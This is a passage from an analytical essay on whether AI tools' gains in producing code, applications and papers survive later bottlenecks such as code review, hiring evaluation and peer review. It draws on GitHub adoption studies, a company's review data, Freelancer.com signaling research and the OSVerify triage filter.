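Demirer and colleagues measured how each kind of tool affected more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They dated each developer's first use of a tool from Microsoft's records or from traces in public code, such as a configuration file that only one agent reads. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately. The matched developer also had to have opened a pull request on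 the corresponding date, since people often try new tools when they are already busy.

The table shows the average gain 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Projects" means the number of repositories a developer contributes to.

| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
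| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |
| All three (approximate) | 1,630% | 290% | 180% | 150% | 50% | 30% |

The bottom row contains the study's best-known result, that commits rise by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. It adds up the rows above, so it includes autonomous agents in the figure for commits but not in the one for releases. Without those agents, commits rise by about 145%, still almost five times the gain in releases.

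These percentages are averages across developers, so they can overstate the growth in total code. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make 11% more commits. Interactive agents had a similarly uneven effect, raising commits by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and by 62% for the most active quarter. Weighting each group by its earlier number of commits gives a gain of roughly 70%, instead of 109%.

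The releases column also covers fewer people, because it leaves out anyone who published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which is most of the sample. Developers who publish regularly are probably more active than the rest, and the most active developers had the smallest gains in commits, so some of the gap between commits and releases may come from comparing different people. Demirer and colleagues find the same decline from stage to stage at different levels of activity, which suggests that this explains only a small part of the gap.

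Developers also chose when to adopt, and some may have done so just before a productive period. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that whole increase came from when developers chose to adopt, it would account for only about a fifth of the gain from interactive agents.

### Inferring the elasticity

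The elasticity of 0.25 used earlier for the gain from extra candidates comes from the same study. Its model applies the constant-elasticity formula at each stage, combining the previous stage's output with a fixed amount of human effort.

Demirer and colleagues fitted the model to autocomplete alone, because autocomplete helps only with writing code, so any gain at a later stage must have come through the earlier ones. They started from the 228% increase in lines of code, applied the formula five times, and found the weight and elasticity that best reproduced the five later gains. The best fit was a weight of about 0.75 on the previous stage's output and an elasticity of about 0.25. The table compares that fit with a version that sets the elasticity to one and uses the weight that gives the correct figure for releases.

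| Stage | Measured gain | Predicted, elasticity 0.25 | Predicted, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 105% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 55% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 30% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 17% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 10% |

Most of the measured gain disappears at the first step, between lines and files, and the rest shrinks slowly. A low elasticity produces this pattern because human effort quickly becomes the limit when the other input more than triples, but matters less when the gain is already small. With an elasticity of one, the loss would be more gradual.

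The estimate therefore depends heavily on the figure for lines of code. If some of the extra lines do the same thing in more words, the first step overstates how much was lost. Demirer and colleagues think this unlikely for autocomplete, because the developer accepts or rejects every suggestion. But if the true increase in code were 100% instead of 228%, an elasticity of one, which implies no ceiling, would fit the later stages about as well as 0.25 does. They call the model highly stylised and the result suggestive, which seems right.

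The fitted model also implies that a tool that only writes code could raise releases by at most about 9%, however much it wrote, and that this ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the stages. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must have helped with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues do find that these agents exceeded the model's predictions for files, commits and pull requests. Autonomous agents exceeded the prediction for pull requests by a wide margin, which makes sense because they open pull requests themselves.

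### Other explanations for the gap

A team that publishes once a month makes 12 releases a year whether each one holds ten improvements or fifty. If pull requests rise by 150% and releases by 30%, the average release contains nearly twice as many pull requests as before, and the amount of new software reaching users may rise by considerably more than 30%. Teams also publish code some time after writing it. The gain in releases built up gradually over the 30 weeks, so a longer study might find a larger one.

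Demirer and colleagues looked for effects on users in four app marketplaces. On Apple's App Store, developers published 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. New apps on Google Play, after a long decline, reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025 and have since recovered to around 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

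Total use of new apps did not grow with their number. In the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, each month's new apps together received a flat or falling number of downloads or ratings in their first three months. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The additional apps may be worse. AI makes it easy to publish something that barely works, but developers still have to test it, polish it and find out what people want. Good apps may also go unnoticed, because people have limited time to look for new ones and app stores have limited space at the top of their search pages. In that case the bottleneck lies with the users, much as market demand becomes the last constraint for a factory. Or it may be too early to tell, since agents had been in wide use for little more than a year. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

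Demirer and colleagues reject the idea that users have switched to apps that suit them better without using more apps overall. They argue that such apps would attract at least a modest audience, whereas a growing share of new apps attract almost nobody. But the number of new apps that find an audience can rise even as their share falls. If monthly releases doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users could well be better off. App-store data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for a large part of programmers' work.

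Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports Demirer's advice that managers use smaller teams and put the freed resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software. The same shift from generation to checking raised the limit on output in the team of ten, and it works only for developers who can do the later jobs.

### A company that set out to double its output

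GitHub's public records show what developers did, but not what their employers had asked for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new repositories, so conditions were close to ideal for raising output with AI.

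The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In the months before the announcement, an active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the tenth month after it, the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company's own measure, merged pull requests per engineer, rose slightly more.

AI probably caused only part of this. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and most of the gain came later as they used it more. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically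 significant at the 5% level, though these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Pull requests that added features roughly doubled per developer, and those that fixed bugs rose 2.6 times. Developers worked only about one more day a month. The gain was much larger in repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, and not clearly different from zero), so anyone whose code is mostly old may see a smaller gain.

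He and colleagues could not tell whether the later growth came from practice or from better AI models, because the company's use of AI was rising steeply whenever a new model came out. Demirer and colleagues saw similar growth among early users of Claude Code, an agent made by Anthropic. They attribute it mainly to the models, since output rose sharply after one release in November 2025. If they are right, a company that starts later can expect to catch up faster.

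### How the company kept up with review

Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company still merged almost as large a share of its pull requests as before, although the smallest-capacity rule predicts a growing backlog.

It managed this by changing how it checked them. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. Roughly half received only an approval with no comment throughout. The table's figures are approximate because they apply these shares to the growth in volume.

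| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19 | 260 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

Reviews with comments rose by about two-thirds, not far from the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer wrote about three a month both before and after. Careful human review thus behaved much as the simple argument says it should, with a fairly fixed capacity per person. The company got past this limit because it did not require a careful review of every change:

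pull requests handled = careful reviews ÷ share of pull requests that get one

If the company had kept carefully reviewing 39% of pull requests, it could have handled about 167 with 65 careful reviews, for every 100 it handled before. It handled 310 by letting that share fall to 21%.

So the premise that people do the checking and do not skip it was wrong, and throughput rose much further than the number of reviewers would have allowed. Anyone who forecast the company's output in June 2025 by counting its reviewers would have guessed far too low. A forecast also needs an estimate of how much checking the organisation will require when the queue gets long, since it can change that requirement much faster than it can train reviewers. Whether the company skipped checks or only found less laborious ones depends on how many faults the AI reviewers catch.

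As volume outgrew review in 2025, the time from first commit to merge rose to at least 66 hours for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests. That figure fell in early 2026 as more changes bypassed human review. Among pull requests that a person reviewed with comments, the equivalent figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of 114. It was still around 73 in 2026, so developers who wanted or needed a careful review were waiting longer than before the surge.

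He and his colleagues also compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge and drew about 9% more comments, but went through no more rounds of revision. Both kinds of pull request were waiting for the same busy reviewers, and the comparison leaves out any delay they shared, so the 20% does not measure the full delay from making code easier to produce.

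### What flat revert rates can and cannot show

Developers can *revert* a merged change that causes trouble by opening another pull request to undo it. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, whereas it should have risen if weaker review had let through many more harmful changes. After the researchers adjusted for how busy developers were, developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence that quality did not collapse.

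The revert rate is much weaker evidence that quality stayed the same. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response. They repair many faults instead, and the steep rise in bug fixes at this company could reflect either faster work on old faults or a larger number of new ones. He and colleagues had no records to tell which. Some faults cause no visible trouble for months, and AI-written changes became the large majority only towards the end of the study. Code that works but is hard to modify may never be reverted.

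Developers who read less may also find fewer faults, so the revert rate can stay the same even when more changes are faulty. Suppose 10 in every 100 changes contain a fault, and developers notice and revert three of them. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 20 and the share they notice halves, they still revert three.

Review also helps colleagues learn how the code works, which the revert rate doesn't measure. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose measuring such understanding directly at AI companies. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as examiners do with a doctoral thesis. If nobody could explain it adequately, work on it would stop until somebody could.

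### Faster merging in open source

Studies of open-source projects often find that AI-written changes merge faster, which seems to contradict the idea of a review bottleneck. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests written with and without AI in the same projects over the same period. Among contributors who had written none of the project's existing code, pull requests written with AI merged in an average of 0.18 days (about four hours), compared with 3.68 days for those written without AI.

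Across all contributors, 79% of the merged pull requests that a person wrote with AI had no comment or review from another person, compared with 20% of those written without it. A maintainer may have read some of these changes and merged them without commenting. But time to merge depends on whether a change is checked as well as how long the check takes, so a project can merge faster by checking less. This happened at the company that He and colleagues studied, where fast, lightly reviewed changes reduced the overall delay.

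Gao and colleagues suspect that people use AI for easier tasks, which would need less review anyway. Their figures differ considerably for changes submitted under an AI agent's own account. Projects merged only 55% of these changes, nearly all of them received some human attention, and they took about 2.4 days to merge. Reviewers may well be more careful when it is obvious that a machine wrote the code.

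*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) made a more balanced comparison. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from five AI agents with an equal number from people in the same Python projects and periods. Changes from all five agents merged faster on average than human changes, but the difference was both statistically significant and more than negligible only for Codex and GitHub Copilot. Even for those two, it was small. A randomly chosen Codex change would have merged sooner than a randomly chosen human change about 60% of the time. Changes from three of the agents drew significantly more comments than human changes, while Codex's drew fewer. The agents' changes were about as likely as human changes to introduce bugs, or slightly less likely.

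The sample contains only changes that reviewers accepted, which favours the agents with high rejection rates. Projects merged 90% of the pull requests from Codex but only 38% of those from Devin. Reviewers also spend time on the changes they reject, and any average based on merged changes omits that time.

Other results point the opposite way. Gao and colleagues cite work by Chouchen and colleagues in which pull requests involving AI were larger and took longer to review because they needed more revision. Bodkin and colleagues report that leading open-source AI projects are producing more code while human reviewers write fewer comments per line. Overstretched reviewers could explain the drop in comments per line, but so could AI writing longer code.

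These findings are compatible because AI-written changes can merge quickly when they are simple or nobody looks at them closely, and slowly when someone reviews them carefully. None of the open-source comparisons shows how long reviews would take if people checked the larger volume of changes as thoroughly as they used to.

### The figure of 91%

Data from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, suggest that code review times rose at some companies while AI use was growing. Articles about AI and programming often cite the data as showing that AI makes review take 91% longer, but teams that use a lot of AI can differ from other teams in ways that affect review, and Faros AI's customers may not be typical. Vendors of this kind can get data from many private companies, which academic researchers rarely can, but they also benefit when managers worry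 about bottlenecks that their products would reveal.

Time in review is mostly waiting, and when reviewers are near full capacity, a small increase in volume can nearly double it. The 91% increase therefore does not show that a reviewer needs 91% more time to read an AI-written change. The table shows how many more pull requests would lengthen the average time in review by 91% for the reviewer in the queueing example, who can handle ten items a day.

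| Share of capacity used at first | Extra pull requests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 48% |
| 80% | 12% |
| 90% | 5% |

A company with idle reviewers could adopt the same tools and see much less delay, while one whose reviewers were already at 95% of capacity would see the same increase in delay with under 3% more pull requests. The 20% that He and colleagues found doesn't test the vendor's number either, because they compared AI-written changes with others in the same queue, not the queue before and after AI.

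## When the effort of producing something served as a filter

Extra candidates lengthen the review queue, but a reviewer can usually learn as much from each one as before, unless the effort of producing it was itself informative. For example, someone who wrote a detailed letter about a particular job had probably read the advertisement and wanted that job. When a machine can write the letter in seconds, employers learn less from each letter they read, and they have more of them to read.

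### How effort separates applicants

The economist Michael Spence explained the mechanism in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Employers can't see ability directly, so they look for something that able people can produce more easily than less able people can. In his main example, education, a degree could raise a graduate's pay even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students found it too hard to be worth finishing.

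A tailored letter can work the same way. Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 20 of them would do it well, and the employer has time for ten interviews. An interview is worth $100 to any applicant. A letter that engages with the details of the job takes a strong applicant one hour, because she already understands the work, and a weak applicant four. At $20 an hour, the letter costs the strong applicant $20 and the weak one $80. A good letter gives an applicant about a one-in-two chance of an interview, which is worth $50, so only the strong applicants write one, and they get all ten interviews.

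With AI, the letter costs everyone about $1. All 100 applicants send one, and the employer has to choose among them at random. The low cost may also attract 200 weak applicants who would not have applied before. The table shows the two effects separately.

| | Applicants | Tailored letters | Strong applicants in ten interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| More applicants, but letters still take effort | 300 | 20 | 10 |
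| Same applicants, but letters are almost free | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| More applicants and almost free letters | 300 | 300 | 0.7 |

Extra applicants do little harm here as long as the letters still distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. Once they don't, each additional weak applicant lowers the chance of interviewing a strong one.

The signal depends on weak applicants needing more effort than strong ones to produce the same work. *Performance Manipulation* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that employers must redesign their evaluations when AI removes that difference, for instance by asking for more creative work and less routine implementation. It adds that AI may help people learn skills, in which case the signal would disappear for good only if AI's abilities grew faster than its effect on learning.

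Effort is an imperfect filter because it also keeps out good applicants who have little free time or write poorly in the employer's language. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a field experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which writing assistance that did not generate text raised jobseekers' hires and wages, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Such help can make good applicants easier to recognise. How much harm AI does therefore depends on whether employers judged applicants by the clarity of their applications or by the effort behind them.

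### Letters on Freelancer.com

Two studies of Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as building a website, suggest that effort mattered a good deal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024. They used an AI model to score how closely each application engaged with the job, and the platform's click records to estimate how long it took to write. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, that figure had fallen to about $15.

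Before ChatGPT's release, employers valued the tailored parts of a letter, while good grammar and a professional tone made no clear difference. Workers who spent longer on an application tailored it more, and a higher tailoring score predicted that a worker would complete the job successfully. After the release, scores no longer predicted success. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores.

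The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Judging by their clicks, employers seriously considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 after. The number they considered therefore grew much less than the number they received, and each cover letter had become less useful.

To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed the letters from it. Without the letters, the model had workers in the top fifth by ability hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, partly because more able workers tended to charge more and could no longer show why they were worth it. Employers gained slightly because lower wages more than made up for weaker hires, while workers lost about 4% of their total gain from the market.

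Their estimates also show why more applicants are a poor substitute for informative letters. The letters' scores correlated with ability at 0.55, while everything else employers could observe about a worker explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, a correlation of 0.17. By the earlier formula for picking the best of many, an employer who chose among 29 applicants by letter would get someone about 1.1 standard deviations above average in ability. An employer who chose among 63 applicants without letters would get someone only 0.4 standard deviations above average.

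*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data on 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs to study what happened when the platform introduced its AI writing tool in April 2023. Only workers with certain paid memberships could use the tool, so the study compared changes in their cover letters with changes in other workers' letters. Access to the tool increased the letters' similarity to the job description by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and actually using it increased similarity by 1.31. Workers whose letters had been less tailored improved more, which narrowed the differences that employers relied on.

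After the launch, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, as one would expect if employers could not tell them from letters written with it. Employers with recent hiring experience reacted more strongly. Employers also gave more weight to reputation on the platform, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. These figures compare the whole market before and after the launch, so other changes may have contributed, including the release of GPT-4 a month earlier.

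Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, but their data end five months after the launch. In Galdin and Silbert's longer sample, the hiring rate fell by 3% and the completion rate by 1%. Employers could still have filled the same number of jobs with less able people, as the simulation implies. But the evidence that letters lost their value as a signal is much stronger than the evidence that the quality of the work declined.

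### Costly and costless screening

An employer might respond by asking for more, such as a longer letter or a take-home assignment. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show mathematically when this works. In their model, the employer can see each applicant's qualifications and work history but not some other qualities that matter for the job. Applicants submit a report about those qualities and can exaggerate, but exaggerating takes effort. Some exaggerate better than others, and among applicants with the same record, this skill is unrelated to how well they would do the job.

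In a simplified version, suppose a strong applicant would honestly score 80 on an assignment and a weak one 60. Applicants can raise their scores by exaggerating, which takes effort equal to the number of extra points divided by their skill at exaggerating. The job is worth 1 unit of effort. If everyone has a skill of 40, the employer can require a score of 110. The strong applicant needs 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 units to reach it, while the weak one would need 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, which is more than the job is worth, and drops out.

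Now AI raises everyone's skill to 400. The employer can still separate the two applicants by requiring 470, which takes effort equivalent to 0.975 for the strong applicant and 1.025 for the weak one. But the strong applicant's effort now cancels out almost the whole value of the job.

If AI raises only some people's skill at exaggerating to 400, a requirement of 110 admits all of those people, weak or strong. A requirement of 470 admits only strong applicants, but it misses the strong applicants whose skill is still 40. Qian and Yu prove that as such differences in skill grow, no rule based on reports does much better than hiring on the visible record alone. Applicants may differ partly because they can afford different AI models. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) finds that this preference does not depend on candidate quality.

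Qian and Yu propose two tracks. The employer hires most people directly on their records and lets some of those it would otherwise reject complete a demanding report. Few people qualify through the second track, but those who do can be better than the last few the employer would have hired on their records.

Their result on cost matters even to employers that still hire well. They construct a case in which an employer that requires a costly report hires exactly the same people as one that ranks applicants only by record, but the report imposes costs on applicants that can approach the full value of the jobs. The employer doesn't bear these costs, so it has no reason to drop the requirement. An employer that finds its letters no longer affect its decisions should probably stop asking for them.

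This assumes that skill at exaggerating doesn't predict how well someone will do the job, which is plausible for a surgeon but less so for a programmer who will use AI at work every day.

Hiring based on a track record also makes it harder for people without one to get started. In *Can labor markets function in the age of AI? The evaluation bottleneck in hiring* (2026), Qian and Yu describe a model by Ashlagi and colleagues in which evaluating applicants is costly. As AI makes application materials less informative, the firm in the model relies more on experience and may turn away newcomers who would have been good matches.

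For example, suppose a full evaluation costs $500, a good hire is worth $3,000 and one newcomer in ten would be good. Evaluating a newcomer brings in $300 on average, so the firm doesn't do it. If a strong letter used to raise the chance to four in ten, evaluating a newcomer who had one brought in $1,200 on average, so the firm did it. Ashlagi and colleagues find that a relatively cheap intermediate assessment can make newcomers worth considering again. In the example, suppose a $50 test passes 90% of good newcomers and 20% of the others. After paying for the test and the full evaluations of those who passed, the firm would gain $85 per newcomer on average.

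### Papers and peer review

Writing a scientific paper used to take enough expertise and time to discourage many people with nothing to report. Ma argues that the effort of authorship signaled seriousness, and that journals and conferences relied on this signal without having planned to. Reviewers can often get a first impression of whether a result is new or important from the abstract, but to check whether it is correct, they have to trace the claims back through the evidence and methods. Each new reader who wants to check the result has to repeat that work.

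Survey articles, which summarise existing research, are especially easy to generate because they need no new results. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the main site where researchers post papers before publication, began requiring surveys to pass peer review elsewhere first. This protects arXiv's moderators but leaves the work to reviewers at journals and conferences. It also delays good surveys, including those by authors who have no other way to reach readers quickly.

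Conferences can get enough reviews to match submissions by requiring authors to review other papers. But reviews now take little effort to generate too. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference were AI-generated. Requiring someone to write three reviews does little to ensure careful checking if a machine can produce all three.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that more papers don't necessarily mean more scientific progress, since the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century without a comparable rise in the pace of discovery. More papers can slow progress if researchers have to spend longer finding the useful ones. The number of submissions is therefore a much better measure of reviewers' workload than of scientific progress.

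Ma would instead have authors submit, along with the paper, a *blueprint* that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Reviewers could then check one link at a time without reconstructing the argument from prose. An AI system might also produce a blueprint with little effort, so having one would be weak evidence of the author's seriousness. But unlike a long cover letter, an accurate blueprint would save every later reader some work.

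### Unsolicited bug reports

Many open-source projects invite strangers to report security flaws, and some pay for valid reports. A false report can take much longer to refute than to write, because someone has to understand the alleged flaw and try to reproduce it. Suppose a project receives 20 reports a month, five of them genuine, and its volunteers have time to check all 20. If 60 false but plausible reports are added, the volunteers can still check only 20, and a random 20 will include just 1.25 genuine reports on average.

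Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet. In January 2026 he announced that the project would stop paying for security reports, to remove the incentive to submit poorly researched ones. Many of the poor reports appeared to be written by AI.

The incentive is easy to see in numbers. Someone will send a report if

chance of success × reward > cost of writing + any fee

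If a correct submission earns $500, a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth $5 on average. Nobody will bother with it if it takes three hours to write at $20 an hour, but it is worth sending if AI can write it for $1. Removing the reward would discourage the guess, but it would also take an expected $400 from a careful researcher with an 80% chance of being right. A $10 fee would discourage the guess and leave the researcher with nearly all of that $400.

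Unsolicited code raises the same problem, except that the sender usually hopes for recognition instead of money. Maintainers could accept contributions only from people whose earlier work they know, but they would lose some of the strangers who might have become regular contributors. Banning AI-written submissions would discard the good ones along with the bad and would be hard to enforce against people who don't disclose their use of AI.

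### Whom the remedies keep out

Fees and the other main remedies all restore some of the burden or information that used to come with effort. Each also discourages some people with good candidates.

| Remedy | Why it discourages weak candidates | Good candidates it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | Long shots cost more than they are worth | People with little money, or who underrate their chances |
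| Cap on submissions | Senders must choose which ones matter most | People with many good submissions |
| Proof of identity or reputation | Senders have a record to show and to protect | Newcomers and people who need anonymity |
| Live test or short trial | Candidates must show that they can do the work | People who can't attend or do badly when watched |

Freelancer.com had both fees and caps when it introduced its AI tool. Free members could make six bids a month, members paying $4.99 could make 50, and those paying $8.95 could make 100. A member who used all 100 bids paid about nine cents for each. With 63 applicants for a job that paid about $108, an average bid was worth at most $1.70, so the fee did little to discourage weak bids. A monthly fee also makes each further bid free until the member reaches the cap. Only members at the $8.95 level or above could use the AI tool, so those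 with the largest allowances could also fill them most easily.

Much of the growth in applications came from a rise in the number of applicants, which a tighter cap per person would not have limited. Between Galdin and Silbert's two periods, the number of applicants rose by 46%, while applications per applicant rose by 23%. The number of jobs in their sample also fell by 17%. Even for prolific applicants, a cap works only if they can't easily open second accounts.

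Reputation is harder to fake than a cover letter, which may be why employers on the platform turned to it. But hiring by reputation disadvantages applicants who have never won a job there, whatever their ability, and their share of applications rose from 13% to 21%. Reputation may also be a poor way to select workers, since Galdin and Silbert could explain little of the variation in ability from workers' visible records.

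Live tests give better information but take more of the checker's time. Talking to each of 17 serious applicants for 15 minutes would take an employer over four hours, which is hard to justify for a $108 job. In Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends live interviews and tests mainly for more valuable work. She also suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. On a $108 job, that trial would cost about $11 and let the employer see actual work instead of a description of it.

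AI could also conduct the interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel that assigned 53,660 applications to either a human or an AI interviewer. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and better short-term retention. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* explains that when applicants can choose their interviewer, the choice can also reveal something about them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites research by Jabarian and Reshidi in which stronger and weaker applicants choose differently. Unlike a polished letter, that signal doesn't depend on how much effort the applicant spent on writing.

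## Making checking cheaper, or doing without it

Fees, caps and live tests reduce the number of weak candidates that arrive. An organisation can also try to check more candidates, or let some through unchecked. If it can check more with few extra resources, the argument's third premise fails, because checking capacity then keeps up with the flow of candidates. Letting some through means that people no longer check everything, so the fourth premise fails.

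Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share of candidates an organisation can check once its human checkers are fully busy:

share checked = m + (1 − m) × V/(κG)

G is the number of candidates, κ is the human time each one needs, V is the human time available, and m is the share of checking that machines can do at any volume. If m is 0.2 and people have time for half of the rest, the organisation checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of its candidates. If the number of candidates doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the organisation checks 40%.

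Doubling the human hours would bring the share checked back to 60%, and so would raising m from 0.2 to about 0.47. At much higher volumes, only raising m helps much. With 100 times as many candidates as at first, the original staff add less than half a percentage point to the share checked, which is almost exactly m. The amount of checking that machines can do therefore matters more as candidates become easier to generate.

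### More human checkers

Experts take a long time to train. A field might have 1,000 expert checkers, lose 3.3% of them a year, replace them with 33 newly qualified people, and need ten years to train each one. If it doubled its intake of trainees today, it would still have 1,000 checkers in ten years. The number would then climb towards 2,000, but take about another 21 years to reach 1,500. Gan uses the 3.3% rate only as an illustration, but any slow-moving profession behaves roughly this way. Over the next few years, a field can get more expert checking mainly by having its existing experts spend more of their time on it.

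The same delay makes a loss of training hard to notice. People learn to judge work largely by doing it and having someone more experienced correct their mistakes. If machines take over the junior work and the field's intake halves, the field still has 1,000 checkers after ten years, but only 750 after 31 years. The newer checkers may also be less skilled because they had less practice. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop".

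So far there is some evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors, but none that checking has suffered. Gan cites payroll data in which employment of 22–25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% in relative terms after late 2022. He also cites a résumé study in which junior employment at firms recruiting people to introduce generative AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters. AI may not be the cause, because the occupations most exposed to it are also the best suited to remote work. In another study he cites, the apparent effect of AI shrank sharply once the researchers controlled for remote work. Gan's own test found no effect on young workers' employment, but his data omit people who never entered an occupation. He describes the predicted fall in the number and skill of senior checkers as untested, since it would take many years to appear.

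Organisations can pay for practice directly. DeBardeleben mentions a proposal, based on aviation and nuclear control, for "manual gates", where people do part of an automated job by hand to stay in practice. Catalini and colleagues favour simulated practice, though they point out that a simulator can only bring someone up to the current state of knowledge. Both approaches use paid hours that produce little or nothing, so a firm that expects its trainees to leave has little incentive to offer them.

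Experience can also make checking more expensive. An expert who works twice as fast as a colleague but charges three times as much per hour costs 50% more per check. Catalini and colleagues expect this higher cost in fields where experience is especially scarce.

Even when the number of checks keeps up, each check may become less thorough. Gan finds that reviews at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, have kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper. But the reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers report less confidence in them. Counting reviews would probably overstate how much the conference's checking capacity has grown.

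### Sorting candidates before an expert sees them

When experts can't read everything, a cheap filter can select what reaches them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built one called OSVerify for AI-written solutions to mathematical problems. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so rejecting one is a serious loss. The researchers therefore cap the share of valid solutions the filter may reject, for example at 5%, and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

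OSVerify splits the work of checking a solution between two AI systems. The first looks for errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter. The second examines every suspected error 16 times, each time judging whether it is real and serious enough to make the solution invalid. If enough of those judgments confirm any single error, OSVerify rejects the solution.

This works because judging one suspected error is easier than judging a whole proof. On a set of research problems, the same AI model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual errors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Having the model judge each whole solution many times and counting the votes helped only up to a point.

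The table shows how many solutions an expert must read to find a valid one. It applies the earlier false-pass calculation to Nie and colleagues' results, assuming one solution in 100 is valid and each filter wrongly rejects 5% of valid solutions.

| Filter | Competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Repeated votes on the whole solution | 65 | 68 |
| OSVerify | 32 | 45 |
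| OSVerify with a trained second system | 12 | 40 |

Compared with voting, OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions that experts had to read by 52% on the competition problems and 34% on the research problems. Training the second system raised these reductions to 83% and 41%. An expert with time to read 130 solutions a year would find about two valid ones on either set with voting. With the trained version, they would find about 11 on the competition problems but only three on the research problems.

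So triage can multiply what an expert gets through, but it helped least on the research problems, which are closest to the work that needs experts. On a third set of problems, OSVerify cut the invalid solutions by about half, and training added nothing. The real gains may also be smaller, because the researchers chose the rejection thresholds on the same problems they used to report the results. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems too hard for the AI system to solve reliably. Stronger models might do better, but people would then use them on harder problems.

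As with rejected molecules, nobody learns how many good candidates the filter has thrown away unless experts check a random sample of the rejects. If valid solutions are very rare, even a large sample may contain none.

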